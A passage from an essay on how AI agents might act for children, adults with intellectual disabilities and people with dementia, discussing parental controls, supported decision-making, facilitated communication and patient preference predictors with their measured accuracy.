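A twelve-year-old girl who is having panic attacks might want to talk to a counsellor without her parents knowing. General Comment 25 supports helping her. The agent should find a service for children, encourage her to tell a parent, and make clear beforehand that it will involve an adult if her life is at risk. If she also confides that she no longer believes in God, the agent should keep that to itself, because she is in no danger and telling her parents would mainly teach her to stop confiding in it. Those who think parents have rights of their own still have a fair argument for disclosure, since her religion may matter more to her parents than anything else about her upbringing.

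Suppose a sixteen-year-old girl asks her AI agent to book an appointment about contraception. The agent should book it, since a clinician will see her and can judge what she understands. A harder case is when her father asks the agent whether she has been to a clinic. The agent should not lie to him, but if it refuses to answer only when she has been, the refusal reveals the visit. It therefore has to decline all questions about her health appointments, starting before she has any. She and her parents should be told about this rule when it begins.

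### A parent who is the danger

Alerts to parents work on the assumption that the parents are safe. Suppose Nadia harms herself because her father hits her, and his account is the one linked to hers. ChatGPT allows a teenager only one linked parent, so the alert would go to him and not to her mother. OpenAI describes no exception for this case. Under Adam's Law, a company need not notify a linked parent about an imminent threat if doing so risks serious harm to the child, though the law does not forbid it. But a separate clause requires companies to notify a parent, if practicable, once they know that a child has seriously harmed herself, and that clause does not repeat the exception.

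A six-year-old may report abuse ambiguously. The agent should tell her that she was right to speak and get a trained person involved quickly. It should not interrogate her, because leading questions can distort young children's memories and ruin the evidence. At present the agent might have nobody to tell. Many American states require particular professions, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected abuse. Adam's Law lets chatbots give children information about abuse but creates no duty to report it.

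If Nadia is twelve, she may beg the agent to tell no one. The agent should not promise that, just as a school counsellor could not, but it can let her choose which adult to tell first and stay with her while she makes the call. If she is sixteen, her judgment about when to tell someone deserves more weight, unless she is in immediate danger or has a younger brother in the house.

Automatic reports would also do harm. Children invent stories, quote films and exaggerate when they are angry, and a false report can bring police to an innocent family. A person trained in child protection should therefore review the agent's reports before they go to the authorities. Parents should not be able to switch this channel off or read what is sent through it. Under Adam's Law, the father could block Nadia's access until she turned 16.

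### Separated parents

Suppose Nadia's parents divorce and give the agent opposite instructions. On ChatGPT, the parent who linked accounts first has the controls. This is a poor way to settle a custody dispute, but it means the software doesn't have to decide between the parents.

When parents disagree, an agent could follow family law. In England, either parent with parental responsibility can usually act alone on everyday matters, but steps such as changing a child's surname need the other's agreement or a court's permission. When Nadia is six, the agent would take her bedtime from whichever parent she is staying with. If her mother tells it to enrol her in a new school and her father forbids it, the agent should do nothing, tell both of them why, and leave the decision to them or a judge. A court order would override both parents' instructions. Parents' rights can't settle such a dispute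 because both parents hold them equally, so courts look to the child's welfare.

When Nadia is twelve, her father asks the agent for a weekly summary of what she says about her mother's new boyfriend. Whether he is worried or collecting material for his lawyer, the agent should refuse, but it should still act on any sign of danger. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to be heard in court cases that affect them, directly or through a representative. If Nadia wants the judge to know something, the agent can help her write it down or reach whoever represents children in that court. At sixteen, she should normally decide which parent's house to sleep in on a Friday, and the agent can tell both parents where to expect her.

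### The handover

When ChatGPT identifies a linked user as 18, the parent's control ends. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the parent and the user both get about a week's notice. The account's other settings stay the same, so some of the parent's choices may remain until the user changes them. If the system wrongly classifies a fifteen-year-old as an adult, her parents cannot correct the error, because only she can verify her age and she may not want to.

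A week is a short time to transfer control of an agent that someone has used for twelve years. A child's evolving capacities suggest a gradual transfer. When Nadia is six, the best protection is for the agent to store little about her, because American federal law lets parents see the personal data that a company has collected online from a child under 13. At twelve, she could start to see what it remembers and delete some of it. By sixteen, she could give most of the instructions, while her parents keep a say over large purchases and serious risks.

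At 18, Nadia should receive the records about her, including a log of what each parent told the agent to do. Without that log, she could not find out that the agent had steered her towards the farm. The agent should leave out her mother's own messages about the divorce unless they contain instructions about Nadia. Companies may have to keep some records even if she wants them deleted. Adam's Law requires them to keep conversations that show serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years, so a crisis at seventeen could stay on file until she is twenty.

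### Predicting what the adult will want

Some decisions cannot wait for the handover. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) opens with the case of Hannah, who is twelve. Chemotherapy for leukaemia has damaged her heart, and without a transplant she will probably die within months. She understands this, refuses the operation and wants to go home. The case is based on Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal made the news in 2008. She later accepted a transplant, and at eighteen said she was glad she had changed her mind.

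Bioethicists have proposed AI preference predictors for adults who have lost capacity. Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether a similar tool could estimate what a child will want as an adult. It would combine the child's own writing, online activity and answers to questions with data about how other people's views changed. Nobody has built one, but an agent like Nadia's would collect the kind of data one would need.

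The value of a prediction would depend on the patient. For adolescents who already have capacity, it could inform their thinking, but using it to overrule them would deny them a freedom that adults have. Wilkinson and colleagues see the most promise in predictions for children who lack full capacity now but will probably gain it, especially adolescents, who have views and a history to learn from. For children who will never have capacity, they think prediction is probably inappropriate, because these children will never be able to confirm it and data from other children may not apply to them.

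Even a good prediction could not support substituted judgment for a child as it does for an adult. An adult who writes down her wishes before losing capacity has a stake in her own future and some right to control it. She does not have the same authority over her younger self. Wilkinson and colleagues consider it incoherent to overrule the girl on the authority of the adult Hannah, who does not exist yet and never would unless the girl were overruled and kept alive. They also distinguish what the later Hannah would have chosen in the girl's place from what she is glad that others chose. Most evidence concerns the latter. The prediction should therefore be one of several considerations in assessing the child's best interests.

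A further difficulty is that a decision can create the preference that later seems to justify it. Suppose 80% of teenagers who have some operation are later glad of it, and 80% of those who go without are glad of that:

$$P(\text{prefers A later} \mid A) = P(\text{prefers B later} \mid B) = 0.8$$

If people tend to end up preferring whichever option they took, a predictor could be right four times out of five about both those who took A and those who took B, and its predictions would still be no reason to choose A over B. Wilkinson and colleagues call these preferences self-reinforcing. They mention a disputed claim that taking puberty blockers makes adolescents more likely to choose hormones later. If the pattern is real, the treatment may have influenced the adolescents, or doctors may have correctly identified those whose identity would last. Wilkinson and colleagues take no side. Preferences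 can also be self-negating, when people regret whichever option they took.

The prediction itself can have the same effect. If Nadia's agent predicts that she will love music, and therefore books lessons, praises her playing and suggests friends from the orchestra, she may well grow up to love music. The prediction would then pass any test of accuracy. When an agent is in daily contact with a child, its predictions may be accurate partly because it has shaped her.

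### Should later regret count?

Wilkinson and colleagues think that if everyone could be nearly certain a girl would come to regret a refusal, that would be a reason not to honour it, though other reasons might outweigh this one. Adults have a duty to protect children from choices that would ruin or end their lives, and judges have acted on this duty by ordering blood transfusions for adolescents who seemed to understand what they were refusing.

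On the other side, Ken Pang and colleagues, writing about transgender young people in 2021, argued that a decision should stand if it was well informed and well considered when made. People have a right to be wrong, and regretting a choice later does not show that they lacked the right to make it. The evidence of regret is also lopsided, since a patient who dies after refusing treatment cannot regret the refusal. People may also be glad of a choice that was a mistake at the time because, as the philosopher Elizabeth Harman has pointed out, they grow attached to the lives they have. It is also unclear at what age a person's regret should count, since a woman may see the same operation differently at eighteen, forty and eighty.

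Predicted regret seems most useful where a child lacks capacity, the choice is irreversible and people tend to judge it the same way whichever option they had. It is a poor reason to overrule a competent sixteen-year-old. In either case the child should hear the prediction, because it may change her mind and she may have information that the model lacks. Hannah Jones changed hers after the adults had accepted her refusal of a transplant. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the adults' acceptance may have given her room to do so, and that she might have stayed opposed if doctors had forced the operation on her. If a court had ordered the transplant at once because it predicted she would be grateful, the order might have made an otherwise correct prediction wrong.

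## Can an AI help a person with a cognitive impairment decide?

Most people gain the right to run their own affairs at eighteen. But relatives, care staff or courts still decide for many adults with intellectual disabilities, even though these adults could tell an AI agent a good deal about what they want.

Daniel, for example, is 34, lives in his own flat and struggles to manage money. He has saved £2,000 and wants to spend £1,800 of it on a drum kit. His AI agent could refuse and tell his sister. Or it could show him in pictures how much he would have left, ask what he would do if the washing machine broke, mention that the noise might bother the neighbours, and then buy whatever he chose. The second approach is called supported decision-making, which means helping a person make and express a decision instead of making it for them.

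### The disability convention

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) made this approach part of international law. Nearly every country has ratified the convention, though the United States has only signed it. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and governments must give them the support they need to use it. Legal capacity includes holding rights and acting on them, so Daniel can own his savings and spend them.

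The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gave Article 12 a radical reading in *General comment No. 1* (2014). It distinguished legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning a person's decision-making skills. Those skills vary, but the committee held that everyone has legal capacity because they are human, and that someone with weaker skills is entitled to more support and always keeps the right to decide. It rejected tests of whether a person can understand and weigh information, arguing that they discriminate against disabled people and presume to measure the inner workings of another mind.

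On this reading, governments must abolish guardianship, not just offer support alongside it. Support must be free or nearly free, and open to people whose way of communicating only a few others understand. The person can refuse it or change supporters at any time. If nobody can work out what someone wants after significant efforts, the supporter must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. The committee also wants protection against threats, deception and manipulation, but people must remain free to take risks and make mistakes, so Daniel may buy the drums even if he might regret it.

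The committee originally defined substitute decision-making by three features: a person loses legal capacity, even for one decision; someone else can appoint the substitute against the person's will; and the substitute decides according to the person's objective best interests. The *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* later replaced "and" with "or", so an arrangement with any one of these features now counts as substitute decision-making.

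### Why most states keep some substitution

Canada ratified the convention in 2010 but reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances. Peru and Colombia have since abolished guardianship for most disabled adults, but few countries have gone that far. In 2023 the committee complained that Germany's reformed guardianship law did not eliminate all forms of substitute decision-making (collected by the International Disability Alliance). The committee has also expressed concern about the large numbers of disabled people under guardianship in Finland (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

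Defenders of some substitution cite Article 12 of the treaty, which calls for safeguards so that measures last for the shortest time possible and undergo regular review. Such limits would be odd for support that a person can end at will, so some lawyers conclude that the drafters expected some substitution to continue. Defenders also point out that no amount of support will help an unconscious man decide whether to have an operation. In *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015, Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued that banning all involuntary treatment would endanger the health, and sometimes the lives, of people with severe mental illness.

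The hardest case for the committee is someone such as a woman who has never used words and may need dental surgery. Somebody has to interpret her will and decide whether to book the surgery, which critics call substituted decision-making under another name. They are right that another person decides, but the committee's standard still changes what that person has to look for, such as how she reacts to hands near her face and what calmed her last time. Others who know her can then use that evidence to challenge the decision.

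England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 keeps the best-interests standard but requires whoever decides to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings and values. It applies when an impairment of the mind or brain leaves someone without the capacity to make a particular decision. In 2015, a hospital trust asked a judge to approve amputating the infected leg of a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness. He lacked capacity, objected fiercely, and would probably die without the operation. Mr Justice Peter Jackson met him and refused permission, writing that incapacity was "not an 'off-switch' for his rights and freedoms". The committee would presumably welcome the result, but the Act does not rank the factors, so another judge might have approved the amputation.

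Other versions of best interests leave less room for wishes. Funer and Hempeler (2026) explain in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that, in the usual order of standards, best interests applies to patients who have never been competent. A US appeals court took this approach in *Doe ex rel. Tarlow v. District of Columbia* (2007). In *Supported Decision-Making*, McCarthy and Howard criticise the court for treating the patients' clearly expressed wishes about surgery as irrelevant. An agent that followed this ruling would have no reason to ask Daniel about his operation.

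An agent following English law would also need to know which decisions Daniel can make. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* reports substantial agreement between language models and medical boards on written cases, but weaker performance on borderline cases, such as Daniel's. The committee's approach is a better default for his agent, because the agent would start by asking what help he needs and would not have to assess his mental capacity.

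### A prosthesis for thinking

In 2009, the philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis proposed that another person could serve as a prosthesis for someone's thinking. They observed that nobody works out a good life alone. Other people shape everyone's ideas, so needing help to form or express an idea does not make it someone else's. An artificial leg does part of the walking, but the person still walks. Similarly, a helper could do some or all of a person's reasoning without replacing the person's view.

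Silvers and Francis wanted helpers to keep their own personalities out of the result and have no personal investment in the role. But a helper should not simply reject an impractical idea. If Daniel's landlord bans drums, his agent might suggest an electronic kit with headphones.

McCarthy and Howard doubt that a helper can or should disappear in this way. Finding alternatives takes imagination and judgment, and many people want help from a friend because of who that friend is. Their test is whether the helper dominates the person by having the power to commit them to things unconnected with their own outlook. To avoid this, the helper must publicly justify the decision in terms of what the person cares about. The person must have a real chance to contest both the decision and the helper, and there must be no sign that they object. They should also have regular chances to confirm the helper,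 and be able to reject a helper without giving a reason.

In some ways an AI fits the prosthesis idea better than a relative does. It will not inherit Daniel's savings, and it can explain his rent repeatedly without getting impatient. But it also has biases. In the voting experiment by Fulay and colleagues, models acting as trustees drifted towards their own defaults. When a model guesses what Daniel means, it relies on text written mostly by people without intellectual disabilities, so if his outlook is unusual, the guess will tend to make him sound more ordinary than he is.

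An AI could therefore work as a collaborator under McCarthy and Howard's conditions, but no one should treat it as a neutral prosthesis. Daniel would need a way to dismiss it without going through the agent or his sister, perhaps a button he has practised using with a support worker. A company can replace the model while keeping its name and voice, so he should get a chance to approve it again after a major update.

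These conditions are harder to meet for someone who cannot object in words. McCarthy and Howard quote Kristina Chew, whose autistic son Charlie speaks very little. When she writes about him, she knows that she may be very wrong about what he experiences and that he may never be able to tell her. An AI interpreting Charlie would not have her years of experience with him, and if she described them, it might only repeat her interpretation.

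### Trials of language models

Most recent trials use a language model more narrowly, to turn a person's fragments into full sentences. Many involve people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. People with aphasia may know exactly what they want but be unable to find the words.

Adikari, Alahakoon and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing impaired language using generative AI for people with aphasia*, had GPT-4o repair 1,982 utterances from 180 people. Annotators had already marked the faulty words and supplied the words they thought the speaker intended. The model's sentences scored an average of 0.80 for similarity in meaning to the annotators' versions. But the examples of possible errors include "I feel tired now" becoming "I feel fine now", which still scored 0.89, and "I don't feel good" becoming "I feel good", which scored 0.88. Average scores were lowest, at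 about 0.75, for people with global aphasia, the most severe type, who may also find it hardest to notice a mistake.

Newer models would probably predict missing words more accurately. But "tired" and "fine" both fit the gap in "I feel ... now", and no model can determine from that fragment alone which one the speaker meant.

The usual safeguard is to let the user approve each sentence the AI produces. In *R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication*, Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype with four people with aphasia, who used it to answer questions about booking a holiday. They gave it an average usability score of 75 out of 100, where above 70 is acceptable. Feedback from the users, a carer and six clinicians included a complaint that accuracy was "sometimes poor". One speech therapist pointed out that users must be able to judge whether the output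 is right, and a participant noted that some people cannot read it.

Even a highly capable user can find that an AI changes how he expresses himself. Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who types to communicate, trained a model on seven months of his own messages and then used it for three months. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model captured his multicultural way of talking but sometimes suggested sharing intimate details with the wrong people. He had avoided swearing and certain jokes because he knew the app was logging his messages, so the model learned from messages that were politer than his usual ones. Weinberg and colleagues limit their conclusions to literate users without cognitive impairments.

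There is less evidence about people with intellectual disabilities. *Co‐Design and Feasibility Testing of an AI‐Based Virtual Reality Application* describes a trial in which ten adults with intellectual disabilities used a conversational AI to prepare for healthcare visits, but participants had to be able to speak English. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) covers 45 people with cognitive impairments, 14 of whom took part only through interviews with their caregivers. Researchers therefore know especially little about the people who would depend most on a model's interpretation.

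### Facilitated communication

An earlier method of helping disabled people communicate went badly wrong. In the 1970s Rosemary Crossley, who worked at an institution in Melbourne, began supporting residents' arms while they pointed to letters or symbols. Douglas Biklen, a professor at Syracuse University, brought the method to the United States around 1990. A helper, called a facilitator, held the hand, wrist or arm of a person with autism or an intellectual disability over a keyboard. People who had never spoken appeared to type fluent sentences, poems and schoolwork. Parents read that their children loved them and had always understood everything.

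Some of the messages accused parents of sexual abuse, and courts needed to know who had written them. In a Maine case, a teenage girl's messages, typed with the speech clinician Janyce Boynton, accused the girl's family of abuse. The communication specialist Howard Shane tested the pair by showing them different pictures. The typed answers matched what Boynton had seen. She stopped using the method and later became one of its best-known critics.

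In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published a larger test, with 12 users and nine facilitators. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, describe its T-shaped screen, which let the researchers show the user and facilitator different pictures. In some trials both saw the same picture, in some they saw different ones, and in others the facilitator saw none. The users also tried typing without help. The pairs typed the correct name only when the facilitator had seen the same picture as the user. When the pictures differed, they sometimes typed the name of the facilitator's picture instead.

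Many other blinded studies, using screens, headphones or messages passed from another room, also found that the facilitators were writing the answers. Supporters replied that the tests made users anxious or that users had trouble finding words. Anxiety might explain a blank or a wrong answer, but it cannot explain how someone names a picture that only the facilitator has seen. The same pairs also succeeded in the same room when both people saw the same picture.

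Saloviita and colleagues note that the facilitators seem unaware of their own influence and are surprised by the evidence. People can make small movements without noticing, as they do with a Ouija board. In 2003 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked volunteers to answer questions by sensing another person's finger movements. The volunteers answered easy questions mostly correctly and gave much of the credit to the other person, who had not heard the questions.

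The American Psychological Association rejected the method in 1994, but some families and schools kept using it. In 2015 a New Jersey jury convicted Anna Stubblefield, a philosophy professor, of sexually assaulting a disabled man. She believed he had typed his consent with her help. An appeals court overturned the conviction, and she later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

### A blinded test for a language model

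A language model does not touch anyone's hand, and software can record which words the person chose and which the model added. But a model may also have the context, fill in what is missing and produce a message so fluent that people believe it. Researchers could test for this in much the same way.

Suppose Ruth, who speaks very little, chooses symbols on a tablet and a model turns them into sentences. A researcher shows her a picture of a woman dropping a cup, and she chooses "woman" and "cup". The researcher then varies the information that the model has:

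| The model's information | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Ruth's symbols only | How well her choices convey the event |
| Her symbols and the true picture | Little, since the model could describe the picture without her |
| Her symbols and a picture of a woman drinking from a cup | If the sentence says "drinking", the context has overridden what Ruth saw |
| No model, only her symbols spoken aloud | What she can convey without it |

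The test pictures need to include unusual events. If women with cups are drinking 95% of the time in Ruth's daily life, a model that always writes "drinking" will be right 95% of the time at home, but only half the time on a test that shows drinking and dropping equally often. Anyone who helps Ruth choose symbols must not see the picture, or the test will repeat the original problem with facilitators.

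Ruth's approval of the sentences needs its own test. Some people with intellectual disabilities tend to say yes to whatever they are asked, especially by someone in authority. The researcher should therefore include some wrong sentences, after warning her, and make sure nobody acts on them. Suppose she approves 90% of the right sentences and 85% of the wrong ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{0.90}{0.85} \approx 1.06$$

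Her "yes" would then be almost worthless as evidence. If she approved only 10% of the wrong sentences, the ratio would be 9 and her "yes" would be strong evidence. The researcher should repeat the test late in the day, because Frisch, Wade and colleagues (*It's Complicated*, 2026) expect tired users to accept longer suggestions more readily. They also propose that users review their own logs and rate how accurate the AI-assisted messages were.

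No picture can show what Ruth wants, so a model that describes events well may still misstate her wishes. Small wishes are easy to check. If the tablet says she would like tea, someone can offer her tea and juice and see which she takes. When the message is an accusation, agreement to an operation or a request to move house, the listener should see the symbols she chose beside the model's sentence, and ask her again without the model. If she cannot reliably reject wrong sentences, the tablet should speak only the words she picked. "Woman, cup" is unclear, but it prompts the listener to ask her what happened.

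## Can people instruct an AI for a time when they lose capacity?

Someone in the early stages of dementia can still explain in detail what should happen after she loses capacity. Suppose Helen is 70 and has just learned that she has Alzheimer's disease. An AI agent already pays her bills and answers her routine letters. She tells it that when she can no longer live safely alone, it should arrange the sale of her house and a room at Fairview, a care home near her daughter, even if she objects at the time. She nursed her mother for nine years and does not want her daughter to do the same for her.

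Five years later, Helen leaves the gas on twice in a week. She is cheerful, spends her mornings feeding the birds in her garden, and says she is never leaving.

### Legal ways to decide in advance

Advance directives usually concern medical treatment. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes advance refusals of treatment binding, but not advance requests. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment needs a signature, a witness and a statement that it applies even if the person's life is at risk. Helen's instruction concerns her house, not her treatment, so it would not be binding in England. Whoever decided for her would have to take it into account, along with what she says now.

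A lasting power of attorney (a durable power of attorney in the US) appoints a person to make decisions for someone else. In England, an attorney for health and welfare can act only once Helen lacks capacity for the decision in question, while an attorney for property can start earlier with her permission. The attorney must be an adult human or, if the power covers only property, a trust corporation, so Helen could appoint her daughter but not her AI agent. The legal force of these documents varies between countries. In Singapore, for example, doctors don't have to follow an attorney's instructions about resuscitation, as Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*.

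In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others to override her later refusal. The name comes from the Greek hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. People with bipolar disorder sometimes sign one to request hospital treatment for future manic episodes, when they expect to refuse it. Dutch law has provided for such documents since 2008. A 2021 survey by Tania Gergel and colleagues found that 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder favoured them. These patients usually recover from an episode and can then cancel a contract they regret. Helen's "even if I object" instruction works the same way, but she will probably never be well enough to review it.

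Most people leave no instructions. Those who do may not gain much, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), which cites a review that found no evidence that planning ahead changes end-of-life treatment or makes it fit patients' goals better.

### Precedent autonomy

Precedent autonomy is the authority of Helen's earlier, competent wishes over what happens to her now. Ronald Dworkin defended it in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, had got to know. Margo read mystery novels but jumped about in them at random, painted much the same picture again and again, and loved peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had met. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo had signed a document,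 years earlier, refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she got once she had Alzheimer's. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People have experiential interests, in enjoying things such as food and music. They also have critical interests, in whatever they think makes a life worthwhile, such as raising children well or staying independent.
2. Critical interests matter more, and they outlast the ability to think about them. If a swindler destroys a man's life's work, the man has lost something even if dementia keeps him from noticing.
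3. The point of respecting autonomy is to let people shape their lives by their own convictions. Someone with severe dementia can no longer do this, so her present wishes lack the authority of an autonomous choice.
4. Her last autonomous decision therefore stands, and following it also serves her critical interests.

On this view, the doctors should let Margo die, and Helen should go to Fairview. Helen's wish to spare her daughter comes from convictions about family she has held since her mother's illness, whereas feeding the birds is only a pleasure.

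The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people take life as it comes and have no grand convictions for others to protect. People who sign directives may also know very little about living with dementia, and nobody checks their understanding as a surgeon would before an operation. Most importantly, a patient with dementia can still enjoy or suffer things, and Dresser thought that policy should protect that patient. On this view, Helen would stay at home for as long as carers could make that safe and she still enjoyed it.

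Dresser had also raised a more radical doubt, drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit. If memory and character are what make someone the same person over time, severe dementia might leave a different person, over whom the signer has no more authority than a stranger would. But this argument seems to have unacceptable consequences. If the woman now living in Helen's house is a new person, she has no claim to Helen's pension, and the agent should not spend it on her.

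Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) accepted that autonomy matters but denied that it requires a view of one's whole life. She argued that a person is still capable of autonomy if she can value things. Valuing differs from wanting because someone who values a thing thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, or bases her self-respect on it. Jaworska discussed Dr B, an Alzheimer's patient who took pride in helping a psychologist with research and dismissed his day centre's activities as "filler". He could not have organised the research, but others could do that for him.

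If Helen merely likes watching the birds, Dworkin's argument may still apply to her. But if she says the birds depend on her and that she has never abandoned anything that did, she is valuing something, and her wish to stay has authority now. She may also still value her daughter's freedom. Someone should ask her about that on a good morning, because she might agree to go.

Jaworska's account is the most useful for designing an agent, because it identifies evidence that could turn up in ordinary conversation. But judging what a remark means is delicate, and a language model could easily mistake a comment about birds for a lifelong commitment, so a person who knows Helen should make that judgment.

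Courts have faced the same conflict. In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, who had requested euthanasia in writing but later gave mixed answers about whether she wanted to die. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her when she moved during the procedure. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may act on such written requests.

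### How preference predictors work

When a patient has left no instructions, someone has to guess what they would want. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, or P3, to make that guess more accurate. Researchers would survey a large population about treatment in many imagined situations and record details such as each person's age, sex, religion and education. A doctor would then enter the patient's details and condition, and the program would estimate how likely such a person is to want the treatment. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) gives the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's and pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics, he probably would too.

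Critics objected that this treats a man as a specimen of his demographic group, however accurate the answer, because his own reasons play no part in it. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. It would be an ordinary language model trained further (fine-tuned) on one person's emails, posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. The family could then ask the model about the decision they faced. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) described an earlier design, in which patients answered questions in advance and named the program on a proxy form. A doctor could then log in with the patient's code and query a model of their preferences. The paper warned that such a program might make decisions the patient had never considered.

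Designers also have to decide what a predictor should predict. A woman terrified of needles might have refused a drip even though she badly wanted its benefits. Earp and colleagues think a P4 should predict the treatment that fits her deeper values, not the refusal. This is sensible, but it makes the predictor harder to test, because researchers can record refusals more easily than deeper values.

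### How accurate are the guesses?

Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. For scenarios involving cognitive impairment, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. One small study in that review, however, found that earlier discussion was associated with better predictions.

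Surrogates may go wrong partly because they consult their own values. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that surrogates' assumptions about life with dementia seem to influence what they recommend. Knowing the patient's wishes does not entirely solve this problem. In a survey described in NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* (2024), 23% of respondents said a surrogate should choose life-extending care for a physically impaired patient who preferred comfort care.

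Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a very crude predictor that used no information about the individual patients. It assumed that everyone wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that nobody wants it otherwise. On a set of relatively easy scenarios, the predictor was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

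Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first predictor of this kind to use machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used what a hospital record would probably contain, and a third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

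Language models have done about as well. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4 predicted treatment choices with roughly 70% accuracy. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, and more answers made little difference. GPT-4 is old now, so newer models may learn more from the same answers.

Sim and colleagues tested something closer to a personal agent. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 told ACPAgent, a prototype built on GPT-4o, which activities and goals mattered to them and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and chose for or against resuscitation in each before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons. Participants reportedly agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases,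 or 86.7%, but that includes nine cases in which they switched to its recommendation after reading its reasons. The agent's recommendations matched their first choices in only 56 cases, or 75%.

### Comparing the scores with a simple rule

High accuracy can mean very little if nearly everybody wants the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* covers 200 pairs who considered treatments for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and surrogates' predictions were right for 96% of them. A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

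$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.960 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18$$

The chance figure is so high because 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes. A surrogate policy of saying yes for everyone would have done slightly better than the relatives did. The same comparison is sobering for the AI systems:

| Who predicted | Choice | Correct | Correct using one answer for everyone |
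|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates in the stroke study | Clot-dissolving drug | 96% | 97.5% |
| Starke and colleagues' best model | Resuscitation | 70.6% | About 65% |
| ACPAgent | Resuscitation in five scenarios | 75% | 71%, using the most popular answer in each scenario |

*Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that 65.2% of older people in a Swiss national survey wanted resuscitation. The 65% figure comes from that survey and assumes a similar share among the people Starke and colleagues studied. The 71% figure for ACPAgent relies on hindsight, since nobody knew the most popular answers beforehand. Even so, using what it had learned about its 15 users gave the agent only about three more correct answers out of 75.

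### Why a stated choice is an imperfect yardstick

These tests compare predictions with what people say about a situation they are only imagining and may misjudge. Only 9.3% of the Swiss respondents correctly judged how often a 70-year-old survives resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it. A model that predicted everyone's answers perfectly would therefore recommend resuscitation for some people who would have refused it had they known the odds.

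The nine ACPAgent users who came to agree with the agent may have done so because its reasons helped them see what they really wanted, or because fluent reasons are hard to resist when a question is difficult. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and counting the users' change of mind as accuracy would reward an agent for being persuasive.

Written instructions have a similar weakness. *Should I State or Should I Show?* found that people whose choices about risk showed more biases were harder for an agent to predict, especially when it relied on their written instructions rather than their past choices.

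Nobody can check a prediction of a patient's wishes with her while she is unable to answer. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, nobody will ever be able to check it, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues acknowledge these limits but point out that they apply equally to relatives' guesses. They suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity, by comparing predictions based on older records with what those people say shortly before they lose it and, where possible, after they recover.

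### Is a personal predictor unnecessary or unhelpful?

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a P4 fails whatever a patient's records contain. If the records include her views on the decision, her family can read them and does not need the model. If they don't, the model has to rely on its general training, which makes it a P3 that sounds like her.

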